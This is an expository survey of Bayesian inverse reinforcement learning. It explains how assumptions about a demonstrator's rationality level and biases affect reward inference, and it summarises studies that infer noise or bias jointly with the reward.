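# Inferring a Demonstrator's Rationality Together with Their Reward Function

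## Reward inference and the assumed model of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer what someone values from what they do. It uses their behavior to look for a reward function, which scores states or actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for behavior that collects a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning is useful to economists who elicit preferences, researchers who model animal learning, and engineers who want a car to learn a good driver's aims as well as the driver's habits.

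People act imperfectly, which makes it harder to infer their reward function from their behavior. Someone who drives home the long way may enjoy the scenery or may have missed a turn. Inferring their values from that drive requires a demonstrator model, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into behavior, including mistakes. Philosophical and theoretical papers call this a planner. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning combines the model with the observed behavior to assign a probability to every candidate reward function. If the demonstrator model is wrong, the method can assign high probability to the wrong reward function. One remedy is to treat the person's noise, biases or skill as unknown too, and infer it together with the reward.

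### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a gridworld, the usual toy case, the states are squares and the actions are steps to neighboring squares. Adding a reward function $R$ gives every action a value:

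$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The first term is the reward in the present state. The second is the value of the future if the demonstrator takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterward. In every state, an optimal demonstrator picks an action with the highest $Q^*$.

Even a flawless demonstrator's behavior may not determine the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a state whose best action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. An agent that keeps returning to the first state may want to be there, or it may be using that state to reach one of the other two. Three quite different reward functions explain the same behavior, so Ramachandran and Amir compute a distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess.

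### The Boltzmann model and the posterior

Their demonstrator tries to maximize total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. Given the reward, each observed choice is then independent of the others, and the probability of a choice grows with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, R, \beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

This is the Boltzmann model, where $\beta$ is the demonstrator's rationality level. When $\beta$ is zero, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the choices approach optimal ones. If one action is worth $d$ more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are $e^{\beta d}$ to 1, so larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. Only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the reward enters the formula, so when $\beta$ is unknown, the demonstrator's choices alone can't separate the two. The model also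 values each action as if the demonstrator would act optimally afterwards, even though the same demonstrator may make another mistake at the next step.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed state-action pairs $D$ gives the likelihood $P(D \mid R, \beta)$. Bayes' theorem does the rest:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, \beta)\, P(R)$$

The prior $P(R)$ represents what one believes about the reward before seeing the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when one knows nothing about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible reward.

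Computing this posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so they sample from it. Their algorithm starts at a random reward function and finds the optimal policy for it. It then proposes a small change to the reward, updates the policy if the old one is no longer optimal, and accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the two rewards' posterior densities. Thousands of these steps may each require planning. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation with a method called ValueWalk. It proposes Q-values and calculates the reward from them, which takes much less computation than calculating Q-values from a reward.

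The person running the inference supplies $\beta$, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They note in a footnote that the probabilities should also be conditioned on $\beta$, but that it is simpler to treat it as just a parameter.

### One choice between two options

Suppose a person chooses once between options A and B. To this person, A is worth either 1 more than B (+1) or 1 less (−1), and both are equally likely beforehand. The person takes A.

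With no later steps, the Q-values are just the rewards. The Boltzmann model then reduces to the logistic form that Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give for pairwise comparisons. The probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$ under +1 and $1/(1+e^{\beta})$ under −1. These two numbers add up to 1 and the prior is even, so Bayes' theorem gives

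$$P(+1 \mid \text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The probability that the person prefers A is 99.3% if one assumes $\beta = 5$ and 62.2% if one assumes $\beta = 0.5$. The observation and the prior are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the value of $\beta$ chosen in advance.

Now suppose the true value of $\beta$ is 0.5, so the person picks the better option 62.2% of the time. After one choice, a learner that assumes $\beta = 5$ assigns a 99.3% probability to the chosen option being better, but it is wrong in more than a third of cases. More observations do not necessarily correct this overconfidence. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of +1 by $e^{\beta}$ and each choice of B divides them by the same factor, so after six choices of A and four of B, the probability of +1 is 99.995% under $\beta = 5$ and 73.1% under $\beta = 0.5$. Four choices of the worse option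 in ten would be extremely improbable if $\beta$ were 5, but the calculation cannot use that fact when $\beta$ is fixed.

The overconfident learner still reaches the correct answer in the long run, because this person's errors are random and the person chooses the better option more often. That no longer holds if the person prefers B on reflection but chooses A because its reward is immediate. Such short-sightedness is a systematic bias, a deviation from optimal behavior in a consistent direction that does not average out. If the person chose A ten times out of ten, the learner would assign 99.3% probability to the wrong answer even at the cautious setting of $\beta = 0.5$. Later sections return to this example without treating the demonstrator's noise and biases as fixed.

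### Fixed demonstrator models in recent work

Fixing the demonstrator model is still common nearly twenty years later. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) pool demonstrations from several people with different preferences and infer both the reward functions and how many distinct ones there are. They use the 2007 likelihood directly and set $\beta$ to 5.0 in all their main experiments. Their sensitivity tests vary the prior probability of creating a new group of demonstrators and the sampler's step size, but not $\beta$.

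In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as Boltzmann choices with a shared $\beta$. They then let $\beta$ go to infinity, which turns each piece of feedback into a hard constraint on the reward. This assumption is reasonable for their purpose of asking what an expert teacher could convey. If the teacher were fallible, however, one mistaken choice could permanently rule out the true reward.

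The same habit extends to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where annotators compare pairs of language model outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. Horter and colleagues observe that practitioners typically hold $\beta$ constant across annotators and comparisons. This amounts to assuming that people depart from their own values only through uniform random noise. Horter and colleagues object that annotators are subject to anchoring, framing effects and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, all of which push judgments in particular directions.

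In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how assuming the wrong $\beta$ affects their method, QVIRL. They say that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify $\beta$, and in their main experiments they give QVIRL the value that generated the demonstrations. For an additional experiment, they took four values of $\beta$, ranging from random to optimal behavior, and trained QVIRL with every assumed value on every kind of demonstrator, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when the assumed $\beta$ was below the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. They measured how much probability the learner put on the optimal action, which doesn't show whether its probabilities over rewards were well calibrated. They leave inferring $\beta$ from the data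 to future work.

### Calibration and misspecification

A posterior is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about nine in ten of the claims it gives a 90% probability should be true. In the two-option example with a true $\beta$ of 0.5, the learner that assumed 0.5 was calibrated and the one that assumed 5 was not.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 random gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations, by counting how often the true reward of a state fell inside the posterior's 90% interval. It did so 88.8% of the time for ValueWalk, 90.1% for QVIRL, and 52.1% for an earlier approximate method called AVRIL. AVRIL's overconfidence comes from its shortcuts in approximating the posterior, so a correct demonstrator model does not by itself guarantee calibrated intervals. The demonstrations came from a Boltzmann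 demonstrator with $\beta = 2$, and QVIRL assumed $\beta = 2$ and used as its prior the distribution from which the experimenters had drawn the rewards. The two good scores are therefore evidence that the computation can be done well when the assumptions are true.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens when assumptions about the demonstrator are false. They used the reward posterior to compute an upper bound on how much worse a learned policy might do than the best policy under the true reward. In one experiment, on 200 random gridworlds, the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. With $\beta = 50$, the true loss often exceeded the bound. Settings above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case calculation. The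 value 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier studies had used for expert demonstrators.

No value of $\beta$ describes that demonstrator exactly. Boltzmann mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward, whereas this demonstrator moves at random in one step out of five, regardless of how much reward the move loses. This is misspecification, which means that no setting of the assumed model matches how the demonstrator really behaves. Here a low $\beta$ compensated for the mismatch well enough, presumably because the errors were still random, even though they didn't follow the Boltzmann pattern.

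The original experiments were also encouraging. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on an agent that had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy and on one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither agent follows the Boltzmann formula, but the method still recovered rewards with less error than the earlier algorithm they compared it with. That comparison used point estimates, though. They checked the probabilities themselves with scatter plots for a 16-state problem, which they judged very close to the true distribution.

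Other mismatches look harder to correct by adjusting $\beta$. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning what the rewards are, and points out that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration." Such a person may avoid a good option for weeks because of one mistaken belief about it. Lowering $\beta$ would make each avoidance weaker evidence that the option is bad, but all of them would still support that false conclusion.

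### Inferring the demonstrator as well

The remedy is to put the assumption inside the inference. Let $\phi$ stand for whatever one does not know about the demonstrator: noise level, type of bias or skill. Instead of fixing $\phi$, give it a prior and compute the joint posterior, the distribution over reward and demonstrator parameters together:

$$P(R, \phi \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, \phi)\, P(R, \phi)$$

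Then sum over $\phi$ to leave a distribution over rewards alone, a step known as marginalizing:

$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_{\phi} P(R, \phi \mid D)$$

For a continuous quantity such as $\beta$, an integral replaces the sum. The formula becomes easier to interpret when one splits the joint posterior in two:

$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_{\phi} P(R \mid \phi, D)\, P(\phi \mid D)$$

Each $P(R \mid \phi, D)$ is the posterior over rewards that the older approach would give with $\phi$ fixed at that value. The final posterior is a weighted average of these, and each weight depends on how well that demonstrator model, together with the prior over rewards, predicted the behavior. If the data strongly support one value of $\phi$, the final posterior is close to the one for that value. If the data support several values about equally, differences between their posteriors make the final one wider.

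Bajgar and colleagues (2024) mention several alternatives to the Boltzmann model, including various models of irrationality and a demonstrator who behaves rationally except for sparse deviations. They note that each alternative only changes the likelihood in the Bayesian framework, and that the framework extends to models that are not fully known. The amount of computation varies. Changing $\beta$ only rescales the exponents and leaves $Q^*$ the same, while changing how far ahead the demonstrator looks requires solving a different planning problem for each candidate reward.

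Averaging over $\phi$ still has two limitations. First, it protects only against errors that some value of $\phi$ describes. If no value represents short-sightedness, a short-sighted person will appear to have different preferences, however carefully one averages over $\beta$. Second, including short-sightedness may not be enough to identify the reward. The person who keeps taking A might be a sensible person who likes A or a short-sighted one who would rather have B. When both explanations predict the choices equally well, their relative weights stay the same as in the prior, and an impossibility result shows that behavior alone cannot in general distinguish them. This raises the question of when treating $\phi$ as unknown corrects the false confidence caused by a wrong demonstrator model, and when it leaves the reward undetermined.

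## Inferring the noise level together with the reward

The rationality level $\beta$ is the easiest property of a demonstrator to treat as unknown. It is a single number that every Boltzmann likelihood already contains, so inferring it adds only one dimension to the posterior. But $\beta$ is hard to infer separately from the size of the rewards because both have the same effect on behavior.

### The scale of the reward

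As the previous section noted, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward's scale enters the Boltzmann formula. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ leaves the exponent unchanged:

$$\frac{\beta}{c}\, Q^*_{cR}(s,a) = \beta\, Q^*_{R}(s,a)$$

The pairs $(R, \beta)$ and $(cR, \beta/c)$ therefore predict the same behavior in every state, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Here the product of $\beta$ and the reward's scale can be identifiable, but neither factor is on its own.

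If a person chooses A over B seven times in ten, the Boltzmann model fits that frequency best when $\beta$ times the difference in reward equals $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. A careless chooser with a clear preference ($\beta = 0.85$ and a difference of 1) fits the frequency as well as a careful chooser who barely prefers A ($\beta = 8.5$ and a difference of 0.1).

Inferring $\beta$ requires fixing the reward's scale by some means other than the data. Normalization allows only reward functions of one size, for example those whose weights add up to 1. The two-option example did this implicitly by allowing only +1 and −1. A prior over reward sizes is a softer constraint. The data constrain the product of $\beta$ and the reward, and the prior determines how that product is split between them. With either method, the inferred $\beta$ depends on the convention chosen. Under normalization, someone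 who hardly cares about the task and someone who cares but is clumsy can both be assigned a low $\beta$.

The lost scale is harmless when the aim is to rank policies for one person. If one policy earns more expected reward than another under $R$, it also earns more under $cR$. The scale matters when the reward must be combined or compared with another quantity. Adding two people's rewards requires knowing how much each of them cares. A robot deciding whether to ask a person a question must weigh reward against the value of the person's time, which the demonstrations don't measure.

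Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a case where the scale matters. They study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. Their main results assume that the learner knows the expert's $\beta$, and an appendix works out what happens when it has the wrong value. The expert then behaves exactly like a correctly modeled expert whose reward is $\beta_{\text{true}}/\beta_{\text{assumed}}$ times the real one, so a learner that assumes half the true $\beta$ infers a reward twice too large. Provided that the rescaled reward stays close enough to the real one, the expert's behavior falls short of what the learner takes to be optimal by at most

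$$\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}} - 1\right)^2 C$$

where $C$ measures how strongly the optimal behavior responds to a change in the reward's scale. This shortfall carries over to the learned reward as an extra error, and more demonstrations do not remove it. The growth is quadratic, so a ratio that is off by 10% costs at most 1% of $C$ and one that is off by 30% costs at most 9%.

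Rescaling the reward causes a loss here because Villin and colleagues' objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The assumed $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two, so an inflated reward produces a policy that is too deterministic. A learner that maximized the inferred reward without the bonus would lose nothing from a change of scale.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

With the scale fixed, the data can provide some information about $\beta$. The table uses the earlier example of a person for whom A is worth either 1 more or 1 less than B. It compares fixing $\beta$ in advance with averaging over two possible values, 0.5 and 5, which have equal prior probability.

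| Choices of A | P(A is better), β fixed at 0.5 | P(A is better), β fixed at 5 | P(A is better), averaged over β | P(β = 5) after the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 80.8% | 50% |
| 7 of 10 | 88.1% | 99.9999998% | 88.1% | 0.013% |
| 10 of 10 | 99.3% | practically 100% | 99.994% | 99.1% |

The learner can't infer anything about $\beta$ from a single choice. Someone with $\beta = 5$ takes the better option more often than someone with $\beta = 0.5$, but the learner doesn't know which option is better, and before the choice it gives A a 50% chance of being chosen under either value. The result of 80.8% is therefore the average of the answers for the two fixed values of $\beta$.

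The result changes if the demonstrator chooses A seven times and B three times. With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the four surplus choices of A give log-odds of $5 \times 4 = 20$ that A is better. With $\beta$ unknown, the learner can also take into account that three reversals in ten would be very improbable at $\beta = 5$. The observed sequence is about 7,700 times more probable under $\beta = 0.5$, so that value gets nearly all the weight, and the probability that A is better, averaged over $\beta$, is 88.1%. The learner can infer the noise level without knowing which choices were mistakes, because the choices contradict each other.

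In the last row of the table, someone takes A ten times out of ten. This looks highly rational, so the weight moves to $\beta = 5$. If this is the short-sighted person who would prefer B on reflection, the learner is now 99.994% sure of the wrong answer, whereas it would have been 99.3% sure with $\beta$ fixed at 0.5. Inferring $\beta$ makes the false confidence worse because the learner treats consistent choices as evidence of rationality, and a systematic bias also produces consistent choices.

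### Estimating expertise and preferences together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, carry out this inference in full, in tasks with many states. Their demonstrators steer a mobile robot across a grid to a goal. The grid has four kinds of zone: roads with a preferred direction, areas the robot should avoid, areas it should drive through slowly, and areas where it should expect traffic. The reward is a weighted sum of five features, which are path length and the four kinds of zone. The weights express the person's preferences, and expertise means how reliably the person's actions serve those preferences.

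They describe expertise with a temperature, the inverse of $\beta$. Their six levels of 0.01, 0.09, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 correspond to $\beta$ of 100, about 11, 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their demonstrator differs slightly from the one in the previous section because it uses soft values, which are action values that account for the person's future noise instead of assuming optimal behavior after the present step. The confound with scale remains, but the values now depend on $\beta$, so each pair of reward and noise level requires solving a new planning problem.

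Their simpler method works on a grid of hypotheses. They normalize the preference weights to sum to 1, which leaves 3,124 candidate vectors, and draw between 5 and 20 of these at random. Combining 20 vectors with the six expertise levels gives 120 hypotheses, all equally probable at the start. After each demonstration, the method updates their probabilities with Bayes' theorem. It then marginalizes over expertise to estimate the preferences, and over preferences to estimate the expertise.

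The other method extends Ramachandran and Amir's sampler to propose a neighboring temperature as well as a neighboring preference vector at each step. It computes the soft values for each proposed pair and averages the visited points to get the estimate. It bounds the preference weights instead of fixing their sum, so it relies on the priors to determine the scale.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested the grid method on 300 simulated cases, combining five environments, five runs, four sizes of hypothesis set and three broad levels of expertise. Each case had 20 demonstrations, and the true preferences and expertise were among the hypotheses. They compared joint inference with two other learners. One inferred only expertise, with preferences fixed at a wrong value, and the other inferred only preferences, with expertise fixed at a wrong level.

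Assuming the wrong preferences distorted the expertise estimates, most visibly for people of high and medium skill. If the learner thinks the driver wants the shortest path, a deliberate detour along a preferred road looks like a mistake. Assuming the wrong expertise also distorted the preference estimates, and policy regret was about two orders of magnitude larger than with joint inference. Policy regret here is the relative gap between the state values computed from the true and the estimated preferences. The comparison is between a joint learner whose hypotheses include the truth and a learner whose assumed expertise always came from a different broad level than the demonstrator's. It therefore measures how much harm a bad assumption can do more than how much joint inference improves on a reasonable guess.

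Five demonstrations were usually enough to place a person in the right broad level of expertise, while the preference estimates needed about 15. Within the least skilled level, the method could not distinguish $\beta = 0.2$ from $\beta = 0.1$ after 20 demonstrations. This is unsurprising, because the Boltzmann formula predicts that when two options differ in reward by 1, these people pick the better one 55.0% and 52.5% of the time. For $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the figures are 88.1% and 73.1%. With up to 40 demonstrations, the joint learner's estimates improved, but those of the learner with the wrong preferences did not.

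For the least skilled demonstrators, the estimated preferences were also further from the truth, yet the regret stayed near zero. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues take this to mean that different preferences produce similar behavior at that noise level. The regret may also be low because it is measured with soft values computed at the demonstrator's true noise level. For very noisy demonstrators, the bonus for randomness makes up so much of those values that differences in preference barely affect them.

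When the truth lay outside the grid, the average error in the estimated temperature tripled and the regret grew about sixfold. Part of this may reflect a change in the demonstrators, because the off-grid temperatures were drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 10, which puts about nine in ten demonstrators below $\beta = 1$. Still, the errors in estimated expertise grew with the distance between the true temperature and the nearest one on the grid, as one would expect if gaps in the grid caused them. A posterior over a grid always adds up to 1, so it can look confident even when none of its hypotheses is right. Adding more preference vectors reduced the regret when the truth was off the grid and slightly increased it when the truth was already on it.

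In another 100 off-grid cases, the sampler did better than the grid. The grid's regret was about 2.5 times as large and its error in estimating expertise about 1.5 times as large, though it ran four times faster. The sampler's regret was higher for skilled demonstrators, whose short, efficient trips contain fewer observations. Its prior on expertise may also have increased regret for these demonstrators, since the prior was centered on a temperature of 5, or $\beta = 0.2$, with a standard deviation of only 1.5.

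They also applied the grid method to six real people, each of whom had marked out roads and restricted areas on a warehouse floor plan and then steered a robot through it once. The estimated $\beta$ was about 3.3 to 3.6 for three people and about 1.0 to 1.15 for the other three. One person in the low-$\beta$ group had driven about as well as one in the high-$\beta$ group, with a similar path length and the same number of moves against the marked direction. The posterior for this person had two peaks, one where the person was skilled (high $\beta$) and didn't care about using the roads, and one where the person was unskilled (low $\beta$) and didn't care about avoiding the restricted areas. The method reports averages as its estimates, which hide these two explanations, so the whole joint posterior is needed to see both.

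Nobody knows these six people's true preferences, so the estimates can only be checked for plausibility. Because the simulations evaluate just point estimates, they show that joint inference brings the posterior mean closer to the truth, but not that the posterior's probabilities are calibrated.

### Fitting β where the reward is known

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, avoid the joint problem by first measuring $\beta$ on known-reward tasks, where the learner knows the reward and can therefore infer the demonstrator model from behavior. They tell a person what the rewards are, ask for feedback that serves those rewards, and choose the $\beta$ that makes this feedback most probable. They then treat that value as correct when they infer an unknown reward from new feedback. This gives the posterior $P(R \mid \phi, D)$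 with $\phi$ set to the fitted $\beta$, which is one term of the weighted average in the previous section, and it ignores uncertainty about $\beta$. They note that in practice one could instead fit $\beta$ to behavior with an unknown reward by marginalizing over that reward, but they don't do so.

A point estimate of $\beta$ can be far off when there are few known-reward tasks. If someone picks the better option ten times out of ten, the $\beta$ that best fits this record is infinite, because every increase in $\beta$ makes the record more likely. The learner would then treat the person's next choice as infallible. Averaging over $\beta$ under a sensible prior would allow for the possibility that the person may still make mistakes.

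According to one of the paper's three propositions about the choice of $\beta$, if the person chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes, meaning that no other reward makes the choice more probable. The proof shows only that the true reward ranks the chosen option highest. This does not establish the proposition in general, because another reward might rank that option highest by a wider margin and so make the choice more probable. If A is really worth 0.1 more than B, and the candidates include a reward under which A is worth 1 more, then choosing A is more probable under the second reward at any finite $\beta$ above zero. The proposition does hold in the two-option example, where the gap between the options is the same under both candidate rewards.

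Another proposition is that a higher assumed $\beta$ makes the learner more confident. At $\beta = 0$ a choice carries no information, so the posterior equals the prior. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the posterior probability of any reward under which the chosen option is not the best goes to zero. The proof only compares these extremes, so it doesn't establish that confidence always rises with $\beta$ between them.

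The remaining result concerns mistakes, and here the proof is sound. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by an amount $\Delta$ under the true reward $R$, then

$$P(\text{choice} \mid R, \beta) \leq e^{-\beta \Delta}$$

The upper bound on the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. One mistake with $\Delta = 1$ limits the likelihood to 0.67% at $\beta = 5$, but to 61% at $\beta = 0.5$. A learner that overestimates the demonstrator's rationality has to look for a reward under which the mistake is a good choice.

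From this Ghosal and colleagues conclude that one should err on the low side when a good estimate is unavailable, which agrees with what Bajgar and colleagues later found for QVIRL. Their simulations support the advice with one reservation. The simulated people moved through 10-by-10 gridworlds with tiles of four colors, and the reward was a vector of four numbers with a fixed norm. Three learners each saw five pieces of feedback. One used a $\beta$ fitted to five pieces of feedback for each of four other rewards, another used the default of 1, and an oracle used the true value. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted learner did much better than the default and nearly as well as the oracle, whether the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops.

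When the true $\beta$ was above 1, the default learner's underestimate of it added little regret, which here means the reward an agent misses by optimizing the average of the posterior. But this learner estimated the reward values themselves less accurately than the other two did. A low $\beta$ is thus a cautious choice for selecting a policy, but it does not give calibrated uncertainty. In the two-option example, a learner that assumes $\beta$ is 0.5 when it is actually 5 assigns 62.2% probability to an answer that is right 99.3% of the time.

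This asymmetry is compatible with the bound from Villin and colleagues, which is larger for halving $\beta$ than for doubling it, because the two settings treat the scale of the reward differently. Villin and colleagues allow the size of the reward to vary within limits, so it can compensate for an error in $\beta$. In the gridworlds, the reward has a fixed length, so an error in $\beta$ instead affects the relative values of the colors or how certain the learner is about them.

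Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases that no value of $\beta$ describes. Fitting $\beta$ still helped with myopia, in which a person discounts the future too heavily, and with a tendency to attend only to the most intense moments. When both biases were present, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for an oracle given the biases. Fitting $\beta$ did not help with optimism, in which a person overestimates the chance of good outcomes.

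They examined two possible explanations. First, the fitted $\beta$ for a myopic person varied little between reward functions, so a value measured on known rewards carried over to a new one. It varied more for an optimistic person. Second, a Boltzmann model could closely imitate a myopic person, but strong optimism produced behavior far from every Boltzmann model they tried. Even together, these properties don't guarantee success. With extreme myopia, the fitted $\beta$ was stable and the imitation was close, but the learner still did worse than the oracle because the behavior was equally consistent with nearly all candidate rewards.

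These results depend on the known-reward tasks and do not carry over to joint inference. The short-sighted person described earlier always takes A. On a task where B is known to be worth more, ten choices of A all count as errors, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero. The learner then disregards the person's later choices and stays undecided at 50%. Without the known-reward task, the same ten choices led the learner that averaged over $\beta$ to 99.994% confidence in the wrong answer.

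The value of $\beta$ also affects which feedback is worth asking for. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only for people with a high $\beta$, even though a demonstration is a choice among very many trajectories and a comparison is a choice between two. For noisy people, whose $\beta$ is low, well-chosen comparisons carried more information, even when $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of feedback. A learner with the wrong $\beta$ may therefore ask for less informative feedback as well as misinterpret the feedback it gets.

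Seven people took part in the user study. Each was given five reward functions in turn and provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key. For each reward, they fitted $\beta$ on the other four and compared the result with the default of 1. Fitting improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and improved it most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The averages pool 35 trials, but each person contributed five of them, so they provide less evidence about how people vary than 35 separate participants would. The experimenters also assigned the rewards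 that participants worked toward, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that such a fitting phase may be difficult to arrange in other settings.

### Low β as a warning

So far $\beta$ has described the person. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, it can fit badly even when the person is acting sensibly, and the best-fitting $\beta$ is then low.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy et al., 2018) uses this to keep a small drone at a safe distance from a walking person. The drone's software predicts that the person will head straight for a known goal, and it treats $\beta$ as a measure of confidence in that prediction. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates these probabilities after every observed movement. Between updates, it moves them slightly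 toward each other so that old observations count for less and $\beta$ can change over time.

In the paper's example, the person steps around a coffee spill that the software doesn't know about. A model with a fixed high $\beta$ keeps predicting the direct route. When $\beta$ is inferred, the detour lowers the estimate within a few steps, so the predicted positions spread out and the drone gives the person more room. The person is perfectly rational throughout, but the drone has to avoid a collision whatever the cause of the poor prediction.

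The drone example took the person's goal as given. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer $\beta$ and the reward jointly for a robot arm. In their leading example, a person keeps pushing the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's reward features do not include distance to the table. A learner with a fixed $\beta$ would still pick the available reward that best fits the pushes, even if the fit is poor. When $\beta is also inferred, the joint posterior moves to low values of $\beta$ for every candidate reward, because none of them explains the pushes well. The pushes then count as weak evidence, so the robot does not draw a firm conclusion from them.

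A low $\beta$ under every reward may come from an unreliable person or from missing features. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of a person's expertise becomes less accurate if the chosen features fail to capture what that person wants. For example, a robot that cannot represent fragility might class someone who handles glassware carefully as a novice.

A high $\beta$ also doesn't show that the features are adequate. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses while their present input still fits one of them fairly well, so the mismatch looks like slight noise. This becomes more likely as the set of possible rewards grows richer, because almost any single correction will then fit some reward. They propose collecting much more input, since eventually no single reward will fit all the corrections, even if each correction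 fits some reward.

### Rationality that varies by state

Using a single $\beta$ also means assuming that a person is equally reliable in every situation. Most drivers are steadier on an empty road than when merging into fast traffic. A $\beta$ fitted to both situations falls in between, so the learner gives too much weight to the clumsy merges and too little to the careful driving.

In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes replacing the constant with a function $\beta(s)$. The argument for tying it to states is partly that states often indicate where a task becomes unfamiliar or difficult. It is also partly practical, because the same features that describe the reward can describe $\beta$, which keeps the computation manageable. The model assigns a probability to a whole trajectory $\xi$ according to the costs of the states it passes through:

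$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, C(s)\Big)$$

Here $C(s)$ is the cost of state $s$, the negative of its reward. Both $C(s)$ and $\beta(s)$ are weighted sums of the same features.

Letting $\beta$ vary by state makes the confound much worse. With a constant $\beta$, the data leave only the overall scale of the reward undetermined, and one normalization fixes it. With $\beta(s)$, a state that the person avoids may have a strongly negative reward, or a mildly negative reward and a high $\beta$. Because the two functions enter the formula only as a product and use the same features, their weights can be swapped without changing the probability of any trajectory. Lerner concedes that the parameters are therefore redundant with a single demonstrator, and that nothing shows which set is the reward and which is the person's limitations. The proposal therefore requires several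 people who share a reward but differ in where they are skilled.

Applying $\beta(s)$ to the choice of action in each state, as in the standard Boltzmann model, would reduce this problem, because one reward function would have to explain the relative values of all the actions in every state. But if a state offered only two actions, a free $\beta(s)$ could still match any choice frequency above one half, so the frequency would show which action the person preferred but not by how much.

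The evidence for the proposal is thin. Lerner recovered the parameters of a simulated agent in a small gridworld by choosing from a discrete set of candidates. He planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, but did not run those experiments.

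## Inferring the type of bias together with the reward

No value of $\beta$, constant or varying by state, makes the worse of two options the more probable one. A model of someone who regularly picks the worse option because it comes sooner therefore has to change the values in the Boltzmann formula as well as the noise around them:

$$P(a \mid s, R, \beta, \phi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{R,\phi}(s,a)\big)$$

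Here $Q_{R,\phi}(s,a)$ is the value the person assigns to an action, which may differ from its real value. $\phi$ now stands for the bias, and the learner infers it together with $R$.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) produces a wide range of biases by changing one part of the equation for $Q^*$ at a time.

| Bias | What changes in the planning calculation | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
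| Myopia | Later rewards count for less, or planning stops after a few steps | a lower $\gamma$, or a horizon $h$ |
| Illusion of control | The person raises each outcome's probability to a power and rescales the results | $n$ |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less likely | $\omega$ |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than gains of the same size | $c$ |
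| Focus on peaks | The most intense moment counts for more than the total | $\alpha$ |

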